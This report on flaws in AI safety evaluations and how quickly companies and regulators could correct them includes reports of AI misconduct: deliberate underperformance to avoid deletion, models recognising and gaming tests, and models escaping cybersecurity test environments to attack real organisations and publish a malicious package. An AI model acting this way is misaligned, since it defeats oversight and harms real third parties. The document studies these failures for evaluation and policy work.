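| China's GB/T 45654-2025 | Numbers of questions and pass marks | National standards bodies | Draft, comment, publication, notice period | 18 months, or 5 for a technical document |
| Company frameworks | Particular tests and danger levels | The company | Internal approval, then notice to the AI Office within 5 business days or publication in California within 30 days | Days |

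## What is known to be wrong with AI safety evaluations, and how quickly have developers responded?

A company can replace a safety test in days, but only if it knows about a fault and wants to fix it. Eriksson and colleagues' review of benchmarks lists technical faults, such as biased or leaked data, poor documentation and score differences that are only noise. It also lists faults in how the field works. Companies compete for the top score, developers game the tests, and a single round of testing before release cannot show how a model will behave once people and other software use it. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and recommends that benchmark makers borrow from ordinary risk management, for example by mapping what a test cannot measure.

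### Tests that models have outgrown

Once models pass a test of dangerous ability, a company can no longer use the test to argue that the risk is low. Passing does not prove that the risk is high, though, because a real attack is harder than an exercise.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the company's first cybersecurity tests to February 2025. Those tests used Cybench, a set of 40 exercises in which a model must break into a computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A year later, the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the safety report published with a new model) reported a score of about 100% on Cybench. Anthropic has since added CyberGym and ExploitBench, which test whether a model can find and exploit software flaws.

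Biology tests are harder to replace. When Anthropic rewrote its safety framework in February 2026, it said its models now passed most of the quick tests. It had also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models may be released before such trials finish.

Good tests of hacking ability are also expensive. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, warned in July 2026 that tests run on a small computing budget may understate what a model can do, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A score below a test's maximum may therefore reflect too small a budget rather than the limit of the model's ability.

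Tests of safeguards saturate too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company built harder tests from real conversations because models had nearly saturated the earlier ones. The company also dropped two tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document to redirect a model. The replacements may soon saturate as well. On one, the share of failed attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with the new model, and on a related test it reached 99.99%.

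### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. According to O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness*, a model that knows it is being tested might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous ability, or act more carefully on a test of behaviour than it would in real use. In a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research, the model o3 read a note saying that high scorers on a chemistry test would be deleted. It worked out the right answers and then submitted a failing score. The researchers designed the situation to provoke this, so the experiment shows that a model can underperform on purpose but doesn't measure how often models do.

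Apollo reported in March 2025 that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often recognised alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In May, Joe Needham and colleagues measured this ability, known as evaluation awareness, across several models. Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Anthropic acknowledged it that September in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to near American levels within months.

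Testers cannot rely on a model to mention that it has recognised a test. O'Brien cites tests by the UK institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

Anthropic now also examines models' internal activity. An automated judge scores each test transcript for signs that the model's awareness of being tested shaped one of its choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the judge found such signs in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The post objects that Anthropic does not report whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

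The few measurements of the effect differ in direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests with the same models facing similar decisions in real use. The tests covered long tasks in which the model met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its results substantially if the description was correct and worsened them if it was wrong.

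By contrast, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took forbidden shortcuts in 34% of runs of one task, but in 7% when the instructions described the task as a test of behaviour. The same change barely affected Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it tentative. The two findings may be compatible, because the added line told the model roughly what the test measured.

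A safety score has a bias of unknown size and direction, so nobody can correct for it the way metrologists corrected for the density of water.

On 3 December 2026 OpenAI published *How we measure alignment* (2026), which describes fixed tests alongside monitoring, simulated deployment and audits that look for misbehaviour. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), the company acknowledged in its statement that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested. Monitoring may be a weak fallback, however. On 2 December the UK institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

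### Safety scores that mostly reflect general ability

A safety benchmark should measure something other than how capable a model is. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren and colleagues, compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general ability. Many of the safety scores were highly correlated with general ability and with the amount of computation used in training.

If a safety benchmark's scores have a correlation of 0.8 with general ability, then general ability accounts for 0.8² = 64% of the variation in those scores. A company could probably improve its score by training a larger model, without doing any safety research. Ren and colleagues call presenting such a gain as progress on safety "safetywashing".

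A high correlation between safety scores and capability is not always a fault. A more capable model may make fewer dangerous mistakes because it understands the question, which makes its users safer. But evaluators cannot then use the score to tell whether a safety method worked, or to detect harms that grow with capability.

The flaw has persisted since it was first described. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applied psychologists' checks of construct validity to 56 benchmarks and found that some safety benchmarks do not adequately measure the concepts they are supposed to. The paper cautions against treating this as a reason to abandon safety tests.

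### Test environments that were not sealed

In 2026 Anthropic discovered that some of its cybersecurity tests had been running with access to the open internet. Its testing partner, Irregular, had built the exercises, and the instructions told the model it was in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had left the connection open without either company knowing.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment. On 23 July Anthropic began checking its own records and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. Among 141,006 runs, it found six in which a model had broken into real organisations' systems. In four, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it within about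 an hour.

Anthropic published its account on 30 July, describing the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. In September it partly withdrew that explanation. Further analysis suggested that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and the company regretted having relied on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It had also found a fourth incident, from January, in records its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

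Anthropic then recreated part of the episode in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. The company is cautious about these figures because the newer models acted only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated.

The AI Security Institute had a similar problem when one of its cybersecurity tests was accidentally impossible to solve. The model being tested ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's test systems, which set off a security alert. The incident caused no damage, but the run could not measure the ability the test was meant to assess.

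Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) lists new rules for the company's tests. Testers must confirm before each evaluation that the environment is sealed, check that the task can be solved, and monitor runs as they happen. Instructions must forbid internet access instead of stating that there is none, since that may be false.

### Response times

| Fault | First public report | Developer's acknowledgement | Change to the tests |
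|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench saturated | February 2026, by Anthropic | February 2026 | Harder tests added, date of withdrawal unclear |
| OpenAI's prompt-injection tests saturated | Unclear | By 3 September 2026 | Two tests dropped by 3 September 2026 |
| Evaluation awareness | March 2025, by Apollo Research | September 2025, by Anthropic | OpenAI began tracking the gap between tests and real use in November 2026 |
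| Safety scores track general ability | July 2024, by Ren and colleagues | None known | None known |
| Cybersecurity tests open to the internet | 30 July 2026, by Anthropic | 30 July 2026 | Stopped on 23 July 2026, resumed under new rules by 31 August |

Developers responded fastest to the open internet connection, which they could fix by changing the test environment. Anthropic resumed its tests at most 39 days after stopping them. Evaluation awareness was acknowledged six months after Apollo's report, and fourteen months later OpenAI announced that it was tracking the effect, but neither step fixed the problem. No developer is known to have changed a test because of the correlation between test scores and general ability, 29 months after Ren and colleagues described it.

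Counting from the first public report, as for other professions, works poorly here because a company that finds a fault in a private test decides when to make it public. By that count, Anthropic responded to the open connection a week before the first public report. Counted from the first known incident, in January, the fault lasted about six months.

System cards also make changes to evaluations hard to date. They come out when a model does, so readers can often tell only that a change happened between two launches. OpenAI explains the removal of its two prompt-injection tests in a single sentence, without saying when scores reached the ceiling, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it relied on those tests for a month or a year after they stopped being informative.

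### Revisions to company frameworks

The frameworks that tell companies when to test have changed more slowly than the tests:

| Framework | Version | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | First version, with tests at least every three months during training |
| | October 2024 | New danger thresholds, and six months allowed between rounds of testing |
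| | February 2026 | Commitment to pause unilaterally dropped, regular risk reports added |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | First version, covering cyberattacks, weapons, persuasion and autonomy |
| | April 2025 | Persuasion removed, AI self-improvement added, deliberate underperformance listed for research |

The main revisions came 13 to 16 months apart, but the tests sometimes changed between them. When Anthropic revised its policy in 2024, it disclosed that it had already replaced the placeholder tests of autonomy named in the old version, a change that arguably required amending the policy first. Anthropic considered the new tests stronger. A company framework allows this flexibility, but for a time the published policy did not describe the tests in use.

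### Why a flawed safety test may outlast a flawed ability test

Saturation gives companies a reason to drop an ability test, as with SWE-bench Verified, but it can give them a reason to keep a safety test. A model that resists 99.99% of attacks looks good in a launch report even if the attacks have become too easy. With tests of dangerous abilities, a company has a reason to replace a test its model passes, because passing suggests danger, but little reason to question one its model fails.

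There is also no agreed replacement, partly because people disagree about what counts as harm. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a study of five developers of safety benchmarks, describes one who ran repeated training sessions for clinicians because even psychiatrists struggled to agree on which answers were harmful. Another thought a benchmark should record such disagreement, since people in different places have different ideas of safety.

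Safety tests that report scores under the same name may not be interchangeable. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of safety benchmarks, found that scores with the same familiar name often have incompatible definitions. Suppose a model resists each attack 90% of the time. One test might report 90%, while another might report how often the model resists ten attacks in a row, which would be 0.9^10, or about 35%.

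Public results are scarce as well. Four of the five developers had never updated their benchmarks after publication and did not plan to. One of the four had given up partly because he never found out whether anyone was using his benchmark. Those who worked in companies relied on private tests, user records and attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and companies seldom share these. The fifth developer estimates an expiry date for each set of questions he publishes, because he expects AI companies to train on them. The five were recruited largely through the researchers' contacts and are not a representative sample of the field, but their accounts are consistent with the shortage of dates described above.

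### The case for leaving corrections to companies

Private control also has advantages, since the few companies that build the most capable models can act quickly. OpenAI corrected the GPT-6 Astra card six days after publication to clarify what its alignment tests could show, and again after 19 days to replace results from a misconfigured health test. Anthropic stopped every cybersecurity test on the day its review began. No accounting board or bank regulator in this comparison has acted so quickly.

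Companies have also published results that made them look worse. OpenAI reported that its models do less well in safety tests than in use, and that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. It also dropped saturated tests on which its models would have scored well.

Frequent changes to safety tests make progress hard to follow. OpenAI warns that readers should not generally compare scores in its current system card with those in earlier ones, because the questions, policies and graders have changed. When laboratories changed the formula for estimating kidney function, doctors could recalculate old results from the same blood tests, but outsiders cannot rerun a private safety test on last year's model, so they have to take the company's word that the new test is better.

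## How quickly could a flawed AI safety evaluation in policy be corrected?

When a code, law or official standard relies on a flawed test, someone has to amend the text, and nobody seems to have done this yet for an AI safety evaluation. The best available guide to the timing is how long older professions took to make similar corrections, adjusted for the ways AI differs.

### Forecasting from similar cases

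This method is called reference class forecasting, or taking the outside view. The forecaster starts from how similar past cases turned out, instead of imagining how the new case will unfold. People who imagine the details tend to be too optimistic. In an example from LessWrong's *Outside view*, Japanese students expected to finish their essays an average of 10 days before the deadline but finished 1 day before it.

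*From Nobel Prize to project management* traces the method to ideas that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg describes its first practical use, in cost forecasts for British transport projects such as the Edinburgh Tram and London's £15 billion Crossrail railway. Britain was the first European country to require it for government transport projects.

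The method has a fairly good record. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 articles and found mostly favourable results. It improved cost forecasts for 420 public buildings in Turkey. In another test it beat two standard techniques, but only when the past projects were similar enough to the new one. Iceland's road administration had little need of it because its forecasts were already good. For 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank, the method would have stopped some that lost money but also some that were worth building.

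Critics argue that projects overrun mainly because they are complex and estimators make honest mistakes, so a correction for optimism treats the wrong cause. Nearly all the evidence concerns construction costs, and nobody seems to have tested the method on how long regulators take to change a rule.

The forecaster has to choose how broad the reference class should be. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study of 52 projects in which narrower classes gave more accurate forecasts but left fewer cases to rely on. The same trade-off applies to the eighteen flawed standards in this comparison, which have a median retirement time of 23 years. Eight of them were wholly or partly under the control of one authority, as most AI rules are, and took between 3 and 28 years to retire, with a median of 13.

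An estimate of how quickly a flawed AI safety evaluation could be corrected should probably draw on many past cases, not only the most familiar, such as LIBOR. *The outside view*, by Collins, describes a 2012 study of private equity decisions in which a broad class of past cases gave better results than a few familiar analogies.

The starting estimate is therefore 13 to 23 years. Any shorter forecast depends on AI being different, and planners have often wrongly claimed this about their own projects, a tendency researchers call uniqueness bias.

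### How long each stage might take

A forecast can still adjust for differences if it is clear where each one applies. The forecast below splits the process into five stages and gives this report's own estimate of the time each one takes. Each stage has a one in ten chance of taking less time than its low figure and a one in ten chance of taking more than its high figure.

**Finding the flaw** covers the time from when a test goes wrong to the first public report. Researchers published evidence of wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam after about six months, of contamination in SWE-bench Verified after ten months, and of errors in MMLU after four years. AI agents can now audit a public test quickly, but outsiders can't audit a private one. The estimates are 2, 9 and 36 months for every kind of rule.

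**Accepting the flaw** ends when the responsible body decides to act. Anthropic acknowledged evaluation awareness six months after the first report, and OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified after eight months. Public bodies have been slower. In January 2025, France asked the European Commission to update the AI Act's compute threshold before the related duties began that August (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). In February, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) described how more efficient training methods were undermining such thresholds. The Commission has not announced a new figure, 22 months after France's request.

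Agreeing on a replacement can be quick when the remedy is obvious. Anthropic rewrote its rules for cybersecurity tests in 39 days. For a statute, the high estimate is five years, the average time older professions took to get from the event that prompted action to a decision.

Formally changing the rule takes days for a company, at least six months for the EU's threshold, and 8 to 39 months for a law, judging by the AI Act and its first amendment.

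**Transition** is the time between a new rule's publication and the date it binds users. It lasted three days for the EU's amendment, about seven months for China's national standard on generative AI, and three years for the American lease rule.

The table gives the low, middle and high estimates in months:

| Stage | Company framework | Official code | Threshold a regulator can amend | Statute | Technical standard |
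|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw | 2 / 9 / 36 | 2 / 9 / 36 | 2 / 9 / 36 | 2 / 9 / 36 | 2 / 9 / 36 |
| Accepting it | 0 / 6 / 30 | 2 / 12 / 36 | 6 / 24 / 72 | 6 / 30 / 84 | 6 / 18 / 60 |
| Agreeing a replacement | 1 / 3 / 18 | 1 / 4 / 18 | 1 / 4 / 24 | 2 / 8 / 60 | 12 / 18 / 42 |
| Changing the rule | 0 / 1 / 2 | 3 / 4 / 9 | 6 / 7 / 12 | 8 / 12 / 39 | 6 / 12 / 24 |
| Transition | 0 / 1 / 3 | 0 / 2 / 6 | 0 / 3 / 12 | 0 / 6 / 36 | 0 / 7 / 24 |

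Adding up the columns gives a median and an 80% range for each kind of rule. Retirement time, as defined for the other professions, starts at the first public report and so leaves out the first stage:

| Instrument | Median from the public report | 80% range | Median from the day the test went wrong | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company framework | 11 months | 1 month to 4 years | 20 months | 3 months to 7 years |
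| Official code | 22 months | 6 months to 6 years | 2.6 years | 8 months to 9 years |
| Threshold a regulator can amend | 3.2 years | 1 to 10 years | 3.9 years | 1 to 13 years |
| Statute | 4.7 years | 1 to 18 years | 5.4 years | 1.5 to 21 years |
| Technical standard | 4.6 years | 2 to 13 years | 5.3 years | 2 to 16 years |

Adding the figures this way assumes that a rule that is slow at one stage is slow at every stage. That is partly true, because the same dispute can delay both the decision and the choice of a replacement. If the stages were unrelated, the median for a threshold would be about 49 months from the public report instead of 38, with a range of 26 to 92. The true figure is probably in between, so the medians may be a little low.

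All the medians are far below the 13 to 23 years of the older cases, mainly because of the second stage. Most of the older standards had no scheduled review, so a known flaw could go unaddressed until a scandal or a crisis. The European code and the companies' frameworks do have scheduled reviews, but if those turn out to be formalities, the older figures are the better guide.

Technical standards are slow for a different reason: drafting them takes years. The standards bodies missed a second deadline in August 2025 and published the first standard for high-risk AI systems in October 2026, 41 months after the Commission's request, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated). The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. If it requested them in January 2027 and the work took as long, the first would appear in mid-2030.

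### The arithmetic of a review cycle

Suppose a regulator looks at a rule only at fixed reviews, R months apart, and needs C months to change it. A flaw that appears at a random moment waits R ÷ 2 months on average for the next review, so the rule stays wrong for:

R ÷ 2 + C

With a review every 24 months and a change that takes 8 months, correcting a flaw takes 20 months on average, 12 waiting for the review and 8 making the change. It takes as little as 8 months if the flaw appears just before a review, and as long as 32 if it appears just after one.

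OpenAI used SWE-bench Verified for 18 months before giving it up. A rule that took an average of 20 months to correct would name a flawed test for longer than that. If each test named in the rule stayed sound for 18 months and the regulator then took 20 months to replace it, the rule would name a flawed test 53% of the time (20 ÷ 38).

The same sum for real timetables gives:

| Rule | Months between reviews | Months to change | Average months wrong | Share of time wrong if each test lasts 18 months |
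|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company framework under the European code | 12 | 1 | 7 | 28% |
| European code | 24 | 4 | 16 | 47% |
| Law on California's timetable | 12 | 12 | 18 | 50% |
| Example above | 24 | 8 | 20 | 53% |

The intervals in the first two rows are maximums. According to Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security*, a company's 12 months start on the day it puts a model on the market. A company that takes seriously its duty to reassess sooner when in doubt will take less time than the table shows.

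The formula is too optimistic in assuming that reviewers always spot the flaw. If they spot it only half the time, the average flaw survives one extra cycle, and the 20 months in the example become 44.

### What could make AI faster or slower

Some features of AI could shorten these times. A few companies build the most capable models, so a regulator has fewer organizations to persuade than a medical society that deals with thousands of laboratories. AI agents can audit tests quickly. Tests are also easy to replace. San Joaquin and colleagues point out that developers usually apply a benchmark only after training a model, so they can run a new one on existing models at once. A bank, by contrast, has to rebuild its systems when it changes its risk measure. Question sets can be replaced this way, but not the long laboratory trials that some biological risks require.

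Other factors could slow correction. Nobody has a good replacement for tests that models can recognise as tests. Companies may gain from a test that is too easy, and governments may disagree about what to change. Regulators who have copied a rule from each other may also wait for each other to change it, as they did with value-at-risk.

The next table applies each difference to a threshold that a regulator can amend, which has a median of 47 months from the day it goes wrong. The adjustments are again this reference's own estimates:

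| Difference | Stage affected | Change in months | New median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few people to persuade | Accepting | 24 to 12 | 35 |
| Continuous audits by AI agents | Finding | 9 to 3 | 41 |
| Replacement is cheap to run | Replacement and transition | 7 to 3 | 43 |
| All three | | | 25 |
| No agreed replacement | Replacement | 4 to 24 | 67 |
| Companies gain from the old rule | Accepting | 24 to 42 | 65 |
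| Parliament or Council vetoes the first draft | Replacement and changing the rule, done twice | 11 to 22 | 58 |
| Other countries have copied the rule | Transition | 3 to 15 | 59 |
| All four | | | 108 |

The lack of a replacement and the time it takes to accept the flaw delay correction the most. Faster audits help less, because finding the flaw takes up a small part of the total time. AI has improved auditing much more than the later steps, so it may simply lengthen the list of known flaws awaiting a decision.

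The EU's threshold has features of both kinds. A new number is easy to write down, and Article 51 obliges the European Commission to update the threshold as technology changes, but it sets no deadline. In this case commercial interest favours a change. MLex reported in August 2025 that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies, and that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission intended to brief national governments on its plans that September, but no new figure has followed.

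Support for a change therefore doesn't guarantee that it will happen quickly. The Commission preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider effort to simplify digital rules, according to MLex, so it did not use the 2026 amendment to change the number. Governments that want less regulation and experts who want better regulation can also agree that a threshold is wrong but disagree about what should replace it.

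*David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised a proposed American safety cutoff of 10^25 operations, the same number the EU uses. He said it was about 100 times below the computation used for leading models and would burden smaller developers. If Congress wrote 10^25 into a statute, an EU correction would no longer apply to everyone, and the American version would be harder to amend than the EU's.

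### Which remedies shorten which stage

An *expiry date* makes a test lapse on a set day unless someone renews it. As with LIBOR, people then can't keep using the test by doing nothing. San Joaquin and colleagues cite a related proposal that the makers of an evaluation should state at the outset under what circumstances people should stop using it. But a sound test could lapse because nobody found time to renew it, which would leave a gap in the rules.

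An official list of withdrawn tests would let the AI Office retire a bad test without waiting for a better one or a new legal text. San Joaquin and colleagues propose that the office notify national authorities of withdrawals and require companies to update the reports on models already on sale. They also propose a right of appeal, with a named contact and a timetable. Appeals would slow the process a little, but without them the office could be reluctant to list any test. It would also need enough staff to keep the list current.

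Naming an owner for each test shortens the wait for someone to accept a flaw, because that person has to respond to reports. The EU's GPAI Code of Practice already makes companies assign four kinds of responsibility for risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2026) explains how companies should do this and provides a checklist. These roles cover risks, so a company could fill all four and still have nobody responsible for a particular test. San Joaquin and colleagues recommend a contact point for each benchmark.

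During an *overlap period*, companies run the old test and its likely successor side by side. By the time the old one fails, the new one is ready and people know how the scores compare. An overlap would have helped readers of SWE-bench Pro, whose repaired version produced much higher scores. But every company has to pay for two tests, and an overlap without an end date can keep a bad test in use, as happened for ten years with the original Minnesota personality test.

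To compare the remedies, suppose that an official code names a test. Without any remedy, the median time to correct it is 31 months from the day the test goes wrong:

| Remedy | Stages shortened | How | New median in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry after 12 months | Finding, accepting, changing the rule | Test lapses unless renewed, and half of renewal checks catch the flaw | 18 |
| Official list of withdrawn tests | Replacement, changing the rule | No replacement needed first, and 2 months for guidance | 25 |
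| Named owner | Accepting | Owner must respond within 3 months | 22 |
| Overlap period | Replacement, transition | Successor is already running | 26 |
| Named owner and official list | Accepting, replacement, changing the rule | As above | 16 |

Expiry dates save the most time of any single remedy, but only if the people who renew the test check it properly. If they caught one flaw in four, the median correction time would be about 42 months, longer than with no expiry date and reliance on outside reports. Combining a named owner with an official list saves slightly more time than expiry dates and does not depend on a calendar. The owner has to be independent enough to admit a fault, which is harder when their employer benefits from the score.

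These remedies do little for a flaw that has no known solution. A regulator can remove a test that models recognise from the list, but would have no replacement. It would then have to choose between a misleading test and no test, much as the metrologists responsible for the kilogram did.

### Four questions that would test the forecast

All four questions were open on 5 December 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the November meeting of the AI Board, which brings together national governments, and mentions no change to the threshold. The board expects to meet again in early March 2027.

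| Question | Probability | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Will the EU change its 10^25 threshold by 31 December 2027? | 25% | Yes if a different number, or a different test in its place, is in force in Article 51(2) on that date. A draft or an adopted act still open to objection does not count. |
| Will the AI Office publish a revised safety chapter of the code of practice by 31 December 2027? | 25% | Yes if the Commission's website carries a new text that replaces the July 2025 chapter and invites companies to sign it. Guidance on the old text does not count. |
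| Will California's 10^26 threshold be different on 1 January 2028? | 7% | Yes if the state's legal definition of a frontier model uses another number or another measure on that day. A repeal, or a federal law that overrides the state's, does not count. |
| Will the AI Office name a benchmark that companies should no longer rely on by 31 December 2028? | 10% | Yes if an official document addressed to companies names at least one such benchmark. A research paper or a staff member's remark does not count. |

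The first probability comes from the stage estimates. A smooth curve through the low, middle and high times for a threshold implies that regulators change 17% of flawed thresholds within 17 months of the first public report and 39% within 30 months. The flaw date for the EU's threshold is July 2025, so it has already lasted 17 months and will have lasted 30 by the end of 2027. The chance of a change in between is therefore:

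(39 − 17) ÷ (100 − 17) = 27%

The Commission put a review of the threshold on its priority list for 2026, which raises the chance slightly. But with less than a month of that year left, it had not published a draft, so 25% seems about right.

The other three are judgements. The code's first review is due by July 2027, and a new text needs at least four months after that, so even a small delay would push the new text into 2028. In California, the first official recommendation on the threshold is due in 2027, and a bill would have to pass that year to take effect by 1 January 2028. The AI Office can issue guidance naming a bad benchmark, but it has shown no sign that it plans to.
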